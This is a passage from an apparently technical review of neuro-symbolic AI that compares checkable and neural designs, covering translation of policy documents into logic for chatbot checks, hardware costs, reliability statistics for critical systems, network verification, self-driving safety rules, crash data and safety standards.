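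An independent check needs a translator that makes different mistakes from the language model. *FOL-Proof* (Clark and Katz, 2026) uses a hand-written grammar of English to derive the possible logical readings of a sentence. A solver then tests whether the language model's formula is equivalent to one of them. If the grammar can't handle the sentence, the system gives no verdict. The verdicts it gave were almost always right in tests on benchmark sentences, but policy documents may well contain more sentences that it can't handle.

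Some sentences have no single correct translation. "Every student read a book" could mean one shared book or a different book each, and Clark and Katz cite an audit in which up to 48% of sentences had more than one legitimate reading. Ryanair's policy offers a possible refund when a flight leaves at least five hours late, but doesn't make clear whether passengers who still took the flight qualify. A solver can't determine which reading the airline intended. Differences between the models' translations can expose the ambiguity, and *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (2026) uses repeated translation to find hidden ambiguities in requirements for medical devices. But if all three models happen to produce the same reading, Amazon's system reports full confidence even though the sentence is still ambiguous.

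Clearer rules help even without a solver. *PolicyGuard* (2026) reports that adding a more explicit version of each rule raised a language model's accuracy on contract review from 76.1% to 84.4%.

A rule may also be missing. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) distinguishes two duties of a translator. Every requirement in the text must appear in the formal policy (coverage), and every formal rule must have a basis in the text (faithfulness). Amazon's fidelity report scores both. A low coverage score can reveal a sentence that the translation skipped, but not a rule that the document itself omits. If the company also requires eight weeks' notice for parental leave but states that rule only in another handbook, the solver will confirm that an employee with 18 months' service can start leave tomorrow.

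The variables can also leave out relevant facts. AWS gives the example of a student who claims the right to hand in homework late because of a fake doctor's note. If no variable records whether the note is genuine, the system may return "Valid". It will probably list "fake doctor's note" as untranslated, so the company's software has to check for that warning as well as the verdict.

Automated Reasoning checks examine finished answers and leave any blocking to the company's software, whereas constrained decoding rules out invalid text as the model writes. A newer AWS service, Greenlight, goes further and stops AI agents from taking actions that would break company policy (Pogorelec, 2026, *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules*). A missing rule in Greenlight's policy could let an agent issue a refund that the company never meant to allow.

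## How the designs trade learnability, exactness and inspectability

The table compares the nine designs. Its "Exact" column lists computations that return the result their rules define for every input, even when the input is factually wrong.

| Design | Learned | Exact | Open to inspection | Supplied by hand | Main source of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision model feeding a circuit (VLC) | Reading the image | The rule | Objects read, rule | A rule for each task | Misread objects |
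| Training through a logic program (DeepProbLog) | Concepts, from final answers | The rule and the probability count | Predicted concepts, rule | The rule and the list of concepts | Wrong concepts, or a count too large to finish |
| Rule as a training penalty | The whole mapping | Nothing after training | The rule, but no steps | The rule | Outputs that break the rule |
| Rule enforced in use (shields, output layers, decoding checkers) | Choosing among allowed outputs | Blocking forbidden outputs | The rule and each block | The rule, often a model of the environment | A wrong environment model or an incomplete checker |
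| Learned constraints with a solver | The constraints | The search, if it finishes | Tables of costs | The form of the constraints, the solver | False or missing constraints |
| Program induction | The program | Running it | Source code | Examples and a programming language | A program that fits only the examples |
| Program compiled into weights | The rest of the network | The program, within limits of number format | Source code, sometimes a trace | The program | Rounding, or a failure to trigger the program |
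| Proof search with a checker (AlphaProof) | Choosing proof steps | Checking the proof | Statement and proof | Definitions and axioms | No proof, or a proof of the wrong statement |
| Policy checks on a chatbot | Translating into logic | The solver's deduction | Rules, premises and verdict | The policy document | Mistranslation or a missing rule |

### Errors move to the step before the rule

Everything in the "Exact" column works on symbols, such as digits a network has already read or a theorem written in Lean. When the rule is exact, the remaining errors come from the step that produces the symbols, which is perception in VLC and translation in the policy checks.

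Further work on the exact part then brings no improvement, so VLC's scores were improved by training the reader and leaving the circuit unchanged.

### What weak labels leave open

The information in a label can be measured in bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. Two random digits contain 6.6 bits of information, and labelling both images supplies all of it. A label for their sum supplies 4.0 bits on average, and a label for whether the sum is odd supplies 1. The rule that two digits add up to a third number supplies none, because it holds for every example. Labels that supply less information leave more ways for a network to learn wrong concepts.

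However, what a network can learn from labels doesn't depend only on how many bits they carry. A network that reads each image separately can learn single digits from the sums of all pairs, but no number of "stop" labels can teach it to tell a pedestrian from a red light if both always mean "stop". A few well-chosen labels can therefore help more than many weak ones, as one labelled image per digit did for DeepProbLog.

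Stein, Naik and colleagues (2025) propose avoiding this training by prompting a pretrained model to produce the symbols, as VLC does. The supervision then comes from the pretrained model's training data.

### Checking one answer or counting them all

The computation that exact methods need depends mainly on how many possibilities the software has to consider. Exact inference during training needs a lot, while exact checking in use often needs little. But Marra and colleagues point out that certifying outputs in use can need much more computation than guiding a network in training, where rough signals may be enough.

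Checking a finished proof with Lean's kernel, or a finished grid with a Sudoku checker, takes little computation because a network or solver has already done the search. By contrast, DeepProbLog has to add up the probabilities of every explanation of a label, and a semantic probabilistic layer has to add up the probabilities of every valid output each time it is used. A decoding checker has to account for every way the text could continue, which is why ChopChop more than doubled the time per token.

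Ctrl-G fills gaps in a text and guarantees that the result meets stated constraints. *REASON* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that Ctrl-G takes more than five minutes per task on a desktop graphics processor.

### Where the time goes

Wan and colleagues measured how six systems divide their run time between the neural network and the symbolic and probabilistic parts.

| System | Task | Symbolic and probabilistic share |
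|---|---|---|
| Ctrl-G | Filling gaps in text | 63.9% |
| AlphaGeometry | Proving geometry theorems | 63.8% |
| R²-Guard | Detecting unsafe content | 62.7% |
| NeuroPC | Classification | 50.5% |
| GeLaTo | Writing text under constraints | 36.6% |
| LINC | Logical reasoning | 34.8% |

These shares depend on the size of the network. With a smaller language model, the symbolic share rose to 69.0% in GeLaTo and 65.5% in LINC, while accuracy stayed about the same in both.

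AlphaGeometry's symbolic part takes 63.8% of the run time but does only 19.3% of the arithmetic, and the hardware spends much of that time waiting. A graphics processor works best when thousands of units do the same operation on neighbouring numbers. Matrix multiplication, the main operation in neural networks, keeps 98.4% of the arithmetic units busy. Logical operations keep only 29.3% busy, because each step depends on earlier results and needs data from scattered places in memory.

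Earlier studies found the same pattern, including *Towards Efficient Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2024), which profiled seven systems. *NSFlow* (2025) reports that in NVSA, which solves visual pattern puzzles, the symbolic part takes 87% of the run time but accounts for 19% of the arithmetic. *CogSys* (2025) attributes half of total latency to moving symbolic data, mostly from the main processor to the graphics processor. However, the symbolic work in NVSA is largely arithmetic on long lists of numbers, so these figures are a poor guide to the run time of a rule like VLC's adder, which takes almost no time.

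REASON is a design for a chip that would sit beside a graphics processor and take over the symbolic work. Wan and colleagues report that it is 12 times as fast as a desktop graphics processor and 50 times as fast as a small one for robots and other devices, and 310 to 681 times as energy-efficient. The chip's figures come from a layout and a simulator, while those for the graphics processors are measurements.

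The paper describes the speed-ups, by factors of 12 and 50, as end-to-end, which is hard to reconcile with its table of run times. The neural network takes at least 36% of the time in all six systems, so cutting the symbolic part's run time to zero would make a whole task at most 2.8 times as fast. The reported factors are more plausible for the symbolic part alone.

Some of the gain also comes from giving up an exact count. Before running a probabilistic circuit, the software removes branches that contribute little probability. This lowers accuracy by at most about a point on the reported tasks, and the average loss in likelihood has a known bound.

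### When a planner saves energy

A symbolic part can also reduce a system's total energy use if it replaces work that a large network would otherwise do. Vision-language-action models (VLAs) turn camera images and an instruction directly into robot movements. *The Price Is Not Right* (Duggan, Lorang and colleagues, 2026) reports that a neuro-symbolic system with a planner outperformed VLAs on long, clearly structured manipulation tasks and used much less energy. In their experiments, fine-tuning the VLA took nearly 100 times as much energy as training the neuro-symbolic system.

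*SkipVLA* (2026) keeps the VLA but uses a classical planner to skip some of its steps. The paper tests two VLAs on three pick-and-place tasks, with 20 trials per task. In successful trials, adding the planner cut the onboard computer's energy use per trial by an average of 52.4% for one model and 29.1% for the other. Pick-and-place tasks suit a planner well, and the savings may be smaller for tasks that are harder to divide into steps, such as folding a towel.

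### One model in two versions

Most studies compare systems that differ in many ways at once. In *Taxonomic Networks*, Wang, Haarer and colleagues (2025) instead trained a symbolic and a neural version of the same kind of model, a tree of categories that sorts images into increasingly narrow groups.

The symbolic version stores a prototype for each category, which is the average and variance of every pixel. It processes one image at a time. At each branch it can put the image in an existing category, start a new category, merge two categories or split one, and it chooses whichever makes the categories most informative about the pixels. The neural version has a fixed tree of eight layers. Each node computes the probability of sending an image left or right, and gradient descent adjusts the weights of all nodes together.

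| | MNIST digits | Clothing (FashionMNIST) | Colour photographs (CIFAR-10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symbolic accuracy | 96.4% | 84.0% | 33.7% |
| Neural accuracy | 96.3% | 86.7% | 38.0% |
| Symbolic run time, one processor core | 86 s | 89 s | 234 s |
| Neural run time, graphics processor | 133 s | 131 s | 169 s |

The symbolic version was more accurate with little training data on all three datasets, and the neural version caught up or overtook it with more data. An older result about simpler models explains why. The symbolic version assumes that pixels vary independently around an average. This assumption reduces the data the model needs, but it limits accuracy where it is wrong, as it is for photographs.

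Run time depended on the hardware as well as the method. The symbolic version updates only one path through the tree for each image, so a single processor core was faster than a graphics processor on the small images. But its either-or choices are hard to run in parallel, and it was slower on the larger colour images. It also used more memory, about 700 megabytes compared with 500.

A symbolic tree converts directly into a neural one. For a single pixel with value x, the probability of going left is 1/(1 + e^−(wx + b)), where

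w = (m₁ − m₂) / v
b = ln(p₁/p₂) + (m₂² − m₁²) / 2v

Here m₁ and m₂ are the averages of the left and right categories, p₁ and p₂ are their probabilities, and v is the variance. If the categories are equally likely, with averages of 2 and 0 and a variance of 1, then w = 2 and b = −2. Averages of 3 and −1 with a variance of 2 give the same w and b, so the neural version keeps the boundary between the categories but not the description of a typical member. To convert it back, Wang and colleagues have to run the data through the tree again and choose the prototypes that fit best.

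The experiment shows a symbolic method learning from data, and learning faster than its neural counterpart when data are scarce. Both versions classify images less accurately than ordinary networks, which score above 90% on CIFAR-10, and the experiment doesn't test whether people understand the prototypes.

### Readable rules, unreadable networks

Rules in a readable notation can still be too long for a person to read. *Symbols and Neurons* (Stan, Sciavicco and Napoletano, 2026), a review of 273 studies, gives the example of a decision tree ten levels deep, which is transparent in principle but may overwhelm a layperson. With two branches at each level, it has up to 1,024 paths. Amazon's 1,467 policy rules may also overwhelm a reader, and 13 million lines of Lean are far more likely to, although a machine can check either easily.

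Extracting short rules from a trained network doesn't make the network itself readable. Stan and colleagues find that compact rule sets miss unusual cases and complete ones become unreadable. Yang (2026), in *Generative Interpretability via Scalable Neuro-Symbolic Models*, recommends readable checkpoints instead. For example, in a customer-service system, a person could see and correct the amount of a refund before the company pays it, even though an opaque network helped produce the amount.

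Yang argues that making the whole network readable would reduce what it can represent. Networks store concepts as directions in a space with one dimension for each number used to represent a token. Granite uses 2,560 numbers per token, so its space has room for only 2,560 directions at right angles to each other, but for vastly more that are nearly at right angles. Networks use these additional directions to store more concepts, with some overlap between them. Giving each concept a direction with no overlap would leave no room for the extra concepts.

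This argument holds for a network of fixed size. A much wider network could give every concept its own direction, and interpretability tools already separate concepts this way. Yang objects that these tools need too many dimensions to run efficiently inside deployed models.

### What systematic reviews found

Reviewers can't reliably say how large these trade-offs are because researchers test their systems in different ways. Delvecchio and colleagues complain of inconsistent benchmarks and no common basis for comparison. Mättas and colleagues coded 152 papers into 313 entries, marking whether each benefit was measured, formally established, merely claimed or not evaluated. They limit every comparison to a particular task, dataset and measure. The trade-offs that recur in their tables are extra cost, narrow guarantees, invalid programs or queries, and deployment risks.

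Stan and colleagues found that evaluation was uneven and that few studies had human participants. Their first recommendation is to report faithfulness (whether an explanation matches what the model computed) and rule satisfaction alongside accuracy, which suggests that many papers still omit these two measures. They classify 45% of the studies as hybrids, 26% as adding knowledge during training and 29% as extracting rules after training. These shares are rough because the collection includes some surprising entries, such as a method for proving who owns a trained network.

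*On the Promise for Assurance of Differentiable Neurosymbolic Reasoning Paradigms* (2025) notes that a "plethora of claims" about trustworthiness have not been fully tested across several kinds of assurance. When researchers do measure more than accuracy, the results can be poor, as with DeepProbLog's low concept scores.

### Do the three properties conflict?

Learnability, exactness and inspectability are compatible, since the Sudoku system has all three. It learned its rules from examples, its solver applies them exactly, and people can read them in its tables. But people supplied the solver and chose the form of the tables.

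Exactness and inspectability can also occur separately. The English instructions that solved ARC puzzles are easy to read but inexact. A program compiled into weights can be exact even if the model's user cannot see the program's source code.

There is better evidence of a conflict between learnability and inspectability. On dashcam images, concept labels improved DeepProbLog's concepts but made its decisions slightly worse. This result isn't conclusive, because better annotations might have removed the loss. Stan and colleagues report that some hybrids lose a few points of accuracy on real-world data, though hybrids often close the gap on synthetic tests. They also note that some researchers consider this trade-off a myth.

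Designers mostly trade off computing, labels and hand-written knowledge. For example, in the digit task, the definition of addition replaced much of the training data. Marra and colleagues call the balance between prior knowledge and data a recurring tension in the field, and warn that incorrect or overly strict rules can make results worse. Writing knowledge down also takes a lot of work. Yang cites Cyc, a project that began in the 1980s, as evidence that nobody can build a symbolic system by hand that is as broad as a general language model.

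For some tasks, more money and more experts wouldn't be enough to write a correct rule. Stan and colleagues, for example, ask what precise rule distinguishes casual conversation from hate speech. A platform could adopt a definition and apply it exactly, but any errors in the definition would lead it to misjudge cases.

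## Does reliability-critical use favour checkable architectures?

The main practical argument for neuro-symbolic systems concerns uses where a failure can kill people, such as flying aircraft, shutting down reactors and driving cars. It goes like this:

1. Before anyone relies on a critical system, its developers need evidence that dangerous failures will be rare.
2. When the acceptable failure rate is very low, testing alone can't supply that evidence.
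3. A system built around an explicit program allows proofs, or checks of each step, that can supply it.
4. Critical uses should therefore favour such systems.

Hardly anyone disputes the need for evidence, but how rare failures have to be differs enormously between an airliner and a car.

### Why testing can't show one failure in a billion hours

Suppose a system fails at a constant rate of λ per hour. The chance that it runs for n hours without failing is e^(−λn). If λ were 3/n, that chance would be e^(−3), or about 5%. After n hours without a failure, an engineer can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 3/n.

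The best-known target in civil aviation is less than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out that even at this rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years. Supporting the target by testing alone would take three billion failure-free hours, or about 342,000 years.

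Testing many copies at once is still too slow. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli consider a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. With 10,000 copies being tested, the first failure would take an average of 114 years to appear.

Fixing faults as they appear doesn't solve the problem either, because the most frequent faults appear first and the rare ones remain. In data from some large systems that Littlewood and Strigini cite, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running. A fix can also introduce a new fault, so the failure-free hours before it become weaker evidence of reliability.

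Testing takes less time for systems that receive few inputs in normal use. If a system receives one input a month and engineers can test ten inputs a second, Butler and Finelli's formula gives an expected test time of 16 days for the same target. But a flight controller handles ten or more inputs a second in normal use.

At its highest level, IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronics, requires functions that run continuously to have fewer than one dangerous failure per 100 million hours. By the 3/n rule, demonstrating this rate by testing takes 300 million failure-free hours. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that the standard highly recommends statistical testing at this level, although another part states that such tests can hardly show ultra-high reliability.

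These results are about ordinary software and apply to hand-written programs as much as to neural networks. They show that developers need another kind of evidence, but not that explicit programs can provide it.

### The case for programs

Belle and Marcus argue that neural networks have weaknesses that matter for reliability-critical use. A network assigns probabilities to possible outputs, so it may produce one that violates a safety constraint. It may also fail when conditions differ from its training data, and experts have no easy way to add what they know. Belle and Marcus struggle to see what other than neuro-symbolic methods could handle knowledge and correctness rigorously, unless scaling up networks is enough.

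*The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic* concludes that neuro-symbolic AI is probably necessary for progress but not sufficient, and that it is no magic solution for trustworthiness. The paper also notes that formal methods may miss harms that nobody can quantify.

In *A Survey on Neuro-Symbolic Auditing*, Guo, Li and colleagues (2026) draw on 150 papers to make a related argument that auditors of high-stakes systems need to prove that a rule holds (verification), reconstruct how a decision was made (traceability) and fix an error without retraining (correction). They rate five families of designs on these abilities.

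| Design | Verification | Traceability | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network recognises concepts, program reasons over them | Low | High | High |
| Rules in the training loss | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Logic programs with neural facts, such as DeepProbLog | Medium | High | Medium |
| Solver guided by a network, such as AlphaGeometry | High | High | Low |
| Language model with a database of linked facts | Low | High | High |

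A vision model feeding a program, the obvious design for a self-driving car, rates low for verification because nobody can prove that the network recognises things correctly. It rates high for finding and fixing errors. These strengths help an accident investigator, or an operator who must quickly apply a new law, but they don't show that failures are rare.

The survey's evidence is also mixed. In one medical study, adding a rule-based system to GPT-4 raised the score for selecting patients from scan reports from 0.63 to a perfect 1.00. For robots and vehicles, Guo and colleagues describe a shift from "probably safe" to "provably safe", and say that 99% safety isn't enough when one failure in 100 can injure someone. Yet SELP, one of their main examples, kept a drone safe in only 95.2% of tests. SELP translates instructions into formal rules with 98% accuracy, so mistranslations may explain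 some of the failures. The survey included only neuro-symbolic designs, so it can't show whether the best purely neural systems would have done worse.

### A simple checker beside a complex system

A stronger argument comes from reactor safety. Britain's Sizewell B nuclear plant has two protection systems, and either can shut down the reactor. One runs about 100,000 lines of code, too many for anyone to claim it has no faults. The other is hard-wired and much simpler. *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) shows how to combine a measured failure rate for the complex system with a probability that the simple one is perfect, meaning it will never fail because of a design fault.

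Let p_A be the probability that the complex system fails when called on, and p_B the probability that the simple one is imperfect. Then

P(both fail) ≤ p_A × p_B

Both systems can fail together only if the simple one has a fault. The formula assumes the worst case, in which a faulty simple system fails every time the complex one does. The probabilities can be multiplied because whether the simple system is perfect doesn't change from one emergency to the next, even when a situation is hard enough to defeat the complex system.

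For example, about 3,000 failure-free trials would support a p_A of one in 1,000, the figure regulators required of the complex system at Sizewell B. If proofs and simplicity justify a p_B of one in 100, the bound is one in 100,000, which would take 300,000 trials to support by testing alone.

This reasoning applies whatever the complex system contains, so that system could be a neural network, with the simple system acting as a shield. This argument is the best reason to put a program in a critical system. However, assessors are uncertain about both probabilities, and their doubts about one may be linked to their doubts about the other, so Littlewood and Rushby need further assumptions to get a usable figure.

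The checker can also act when it shouldn't. An unnecessary reactor shutdown is expensive but safe, whereas unnecessary hard braking on a motorway can cause a crash.

### Shared perception

Littlewood and Strigini point out that a proof applies to a formal description of a product and its environment, not to the product in the real world. For a self-driving car, much of the difference between the two is in perception, as with the network that classified pedestrians as red lights.

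Suppose a planner proposes a dangerous manoeuvre in one of 10,000 situations, and its checker has a one-in-100 chance of being imperfect. The formula gives an upper bound of one dangerous failure in a million situations. But if both rely on the same perception network, and that network misses a pedestrian in one of 100,000 situations, dangerous failures could be ten times as frequent as the bound, and making the checker more reliable wouldn't prevent them.

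Airbus uses independently developed software in its flight controls, and Littlewood and Rushby report a very good record where it does. In 2008, however, an A330 had an accident near Learmonth, Australia, because a single piece of software with no independent backup mishandled readings of the aircraft's angle to the airflow.

One remedy is to give the car two perception systems with different sensors, but both may miss the same hazard because some hazards are hard for either system to detect. If each system misses one hazard in 10,000 and their errors are independent, both will miss only one in 100 million. Suppose instead that 1% of hazards are hard, such as a half-hidden child in fog, and that each system independently misses 1% of those and none of the others. Each still misses one hazard in 10,000 overall, but both now miss one in a million, 100 times as many as if all their errors were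 independent. Experiments with independently written programs have also found that they fail on the same inputs more often than independence predicts.

An advantage of checkable designs is that a proven rule leaves less to test. Engineers can then concentrate on perception, which they can score on every labelled image instead of waiting for crashes. However, the 3/n rule applies to perception errors too, and Marra and colleagues list it as an open problem to determine when guarantees for the parts of a system extend to the whole.

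### Proving properties of a network directly

Researchers can prove properties of some neural networks without a separate program. The usual example is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its designers first stored its advice in a table of about two gigabytes. Researchers later trained 45 small networks to approximate the table, reducing the memory needed to less than three megabytes. Each network takes five numbers, including the distance to the other aircraft and the speeds of both, and scores five options: no turn, or a weak or strong turn to either side.

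In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues presented Reluplex, a solver that can prove statements about such networks for whole ranges of inputs. A tiny network shows how this is possible:

y = relu(x) − relu(x − 1)

One can prove that y never exceeds 1 by checking which units are active. If x is below 0, neither unit is active, and y is 0. If x is between 0 and 1, only the first is active, and y equals x. If x is above 1, both are active, and y is x − (x − 1) = 1. These cases cover every possible input, including untested ones.

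Each ACAS Xu network has 300 ReLU units, which gives up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations of active and inactive units. Reluplex avoids checking most of these by splitting a problem into cases only when necessary. It proved that some safety properties held, found inputs that violated others, and timed out on the rest.

ACAS Xu is therefore a counterexample to the claim that only explicit programs allow proofs, but it is an easy case. Guo and colleagues note that verification gets exponentially harder as a network gets deeper and wider, so large language models cannot be verified without drastic simplification. They also describe SEVIN, which compresses camera images about 600-fold, then checks each property in under a second. Such a proof depends on how well the compressed form represents real images.

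Whether a network can be verified depends on its inputs as much as its size. "The other aircraft is less than 500 metres away" is a simple condition on one of ACAS Xu's inputs. Nobody can write a similar condition on pixels that is true exactly when an image shows a pedestrian. Without that condition, even a solver with unlimited computing power would have no specification to prove, and adding a program after the network doesn't change that.

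### Critical software with no network in use

When a system's inputs are already numbers, such as a reactor's temperature and pressure, it may not need a neural network. A language model can write an ordinary program and a proof that the program meets its specification, and engineers can deploy the program without the model. On an aircraft with enough memory, ACAS Xu could use its original lookup table instead of a network.

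In 1993 Littlewood and Strigini thought that proofs might one day give practically complete assurance for small, well-understood problems, but they knew of no case where proofs had done so. Since then, researchers have proved the correctness of most of the CompCert C compiler and of the seL4 operating-system kernel. These proofs took years of expert work, and language models that write millions of lines of Lean should greatly reduce that work. The specification can still be wrong, as can any translation from ordinary language into logic.

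This option supports checkable programs but weakens the case for neuro-symbolic systems, because the network is used only before the system is deployed. Neuro-symbolic systems are then needed mainly for tasks that require a network during operation, such as recognising a cyclist, where proofs are weakest.

### Whether better networks change the argument

Belle and Marcus support their case against scaling with 2025 studies from Apple and Salesforce, in which language models did badly on algorithms and multi-turn tasks. Those results are out of date as a measure of ability. The best models of 2026, for example, rarely get typed arithmetic wrong.

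However, the argument from testing applies even to networks that perform well. If a larger network failed only once in a billion hours, its developers would still need billions of hours of testing to show it. Scaling can lower the failure rate, but it makes direct proofs harder.

Someone who cares about lives will judge a system by its actual failure rate. Suppose an end-to-end system causes one serious injury per ten million hours, while a system with a proven rule layer causes two because its perception is worse. If both rates are well measured, choosing the second system because of its proof would injure more people. The proof is useful as evidence where the failure rate can't be measured, or as a way to lower that rate, but it can't outweigh a worse record. Much therefore depends on whether people can measure the required failure rate, which they partly can in driving.

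### How driving systems combine networks and rules

Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance systems, has published the most explicit rules. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, all of Mobileye, set them out in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). The rule for following another car assumes the worst. The car behind accelerates throughout its response time ρ and then brakes gently, while the car ahead brakes as hard as it can. The minimum safe distance is

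d = vρ + aρ²/2 + (v + aρ)²/2b − u²/2B

Here v is the speed of the car behind, u the speed of the car ahead, a the rear car's maximum acceleration, b its braking rate and B the front car's maximum braking rate. If the result is negative, the minimum distance is zero. With both cars at 20 metres per second, a response time of half a second, and a = 2, b = 4 and B = 8, the distance is 10 + 0.25 + 55.1 − 25 = 40.4 metres. Anyone can check that calculation, but if the true gap is 30 metres and the perception system reports 45, the rule will allow a gap that is too short.

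The other companies' designs don't divide neatly into checkable and end-to-end ones:

| Company | Who or what plans the driving | Explicit checks described by the company |
|---|---|---|
| Mobileye | A mixture of learned and engineered parts | Safe-distance rules, with separate camera and radar-lidar perception |
| Waymo | A large trained model that also outputs objects and road features | A layer in the car that validates planned paths |
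| Nvidia | An end-to-end network | A conventional safety system running in parallel |
| Tesla | An end-to-end network from camera images to controls | No comparable rule layer is central to its design |
| Wayve | An end-to-end network from sensor data to a driving plan | Learned driving is central, with safety engineering around it |

The Waymo entry is based on the company's December 2025 account, and the Nvidia entry is based on its January 2026 description of the software in the Mercedes-Benz CLA. Tesla said in 2024 that version 12 of its driving software had replaced more than 300,000 lines of hand-written code with a neural network. Tesla has also shown that its network can output intermediate results, such as a map of occupied space, so engineers can inspect some of what it detects. Cars from any of these companies may also have ordinary automatic emergency braking.

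### What the crash data can show

Waymo reported in September 2026 that its cars had driven 270 million miles without a human driver by the end of June. They were in 82% fewer crashes with injuries than Waymo's benchmark for human drivers, and 95% fewer with serious injuries or deaths. The 82% reduction amounts to 841 fewer crashes, which implies about 185 instead of roughly 1,026.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by insurers, found a smaller but still large difference, with 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, over about 50 million miles (TechSpot, *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*, 2026). Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) reports that the comparison was different in Austin. In *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint*, Hughes (2026)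 cautions that crash data are much harder to sort through for autonomous vehicles than for human drivers. Quartz (2026) adds that Waymo's cars drive only on urban roads that the company has already mapped.

Even with these reservations, the data are good evidence that a system that relies on unproven neural perception can injure fewer people than human drivers, at least on the roads where Waymo operates. For injuries, operating experience can therefore supply much of the evidence that testing can't supply in aviation. But the mileage accumulates after deployment, so it can't justify the first driverless trip. Companies work up to that trip gradually, with simulation, human safety drivers and small service areas.

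Deaths are harder to measure. Even if Waymo's cars had been in no fatal crashes, 270 million miles would only be enough to show that the rate was below about 1.1 per 100 million miles, which is close to the average death rate on all American roads. At an assumed average of 20 miles per hour, the same distance takes 13.5 million hours. That is enough to rule out a failure rate above roughly 220 per billion hours, while aviation's target is one per billion hours.

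The total also combines miles driven by many versions of Waymo's software. If a new version plans differently, the older versions' miles are weaker evidence about it, for the same reason that Littlewood and Strigini distrust test results from before a fix.

The data provide very little evidence about architecture. Waymo's cars differ from Tesla's in their sensors, maps, service areas and use of remote staff, as well as in how they plan. For most of the miles driven with Tesla's software, a human driver was required to supervise, so crash rates for those miles measure the car and driver together. A lower rate for Waymo could come from lidar or careful route selection rather than its checks on planned paths.

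A fairer test would keep the car, sensors and roads the same and change only the checking. A company could record every case in which the rule layer overrode the network, then simulate what would have happened without the override. It would also have to count the times an override created a danger. For driving, these figures would be much better evidence than comparisons between companies.

### What safety guidance asks of learned components

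Safety guidance now allows learned components in some roles, but it requires much more than a good test score. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's 2024 guidance sets out an approach called "learning assurance" for machine learning that assists people or works with them. Developers must define the conditions in which the component will operate, show that their data represent those conditions, and provide evidence that the trained model generalises and stays stable when inputs vary slightly. They must also monitor it in use. The guidance covers models that finish learning before approval, so a component can't keep learning in flight.

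The US Federal Aviation Administration's 2024 roadmap distinguishes between systems that have finished learning and those that continue to learn. It recommends starting with lower-risk uses and building on experience.

For cars, ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken, such as a camera that misreads a shadow. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, covers AI specifically and requires safety requirements, suitable data and a structured argument that the component is safe enough. UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products, also requires a safety case, meaning an argument backed by evidence, and lets the developer choose the technology.

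None of these documents requires a neuro-symbolic design, but they support the demand for evidence before use. They also emphasise defined operating conditions. This matches one of the alternatives Marra and colleagues suggest when full certification isn't feasible, which is a guarantee that holds only under stated conditions.

The closest match to the reactor argument is ASTM F3269, a standard practice for aircraft. It describes how a trusted monitor can watch a complex function that nobody has fully verified and switch to a simpler backup before the aircraft leaves its safe limits. The monitor works best on quantities such as altitude and speed, which aircraft measure with several dedicated instruments, whereas a car has no such instrument for detecting pedestrians.
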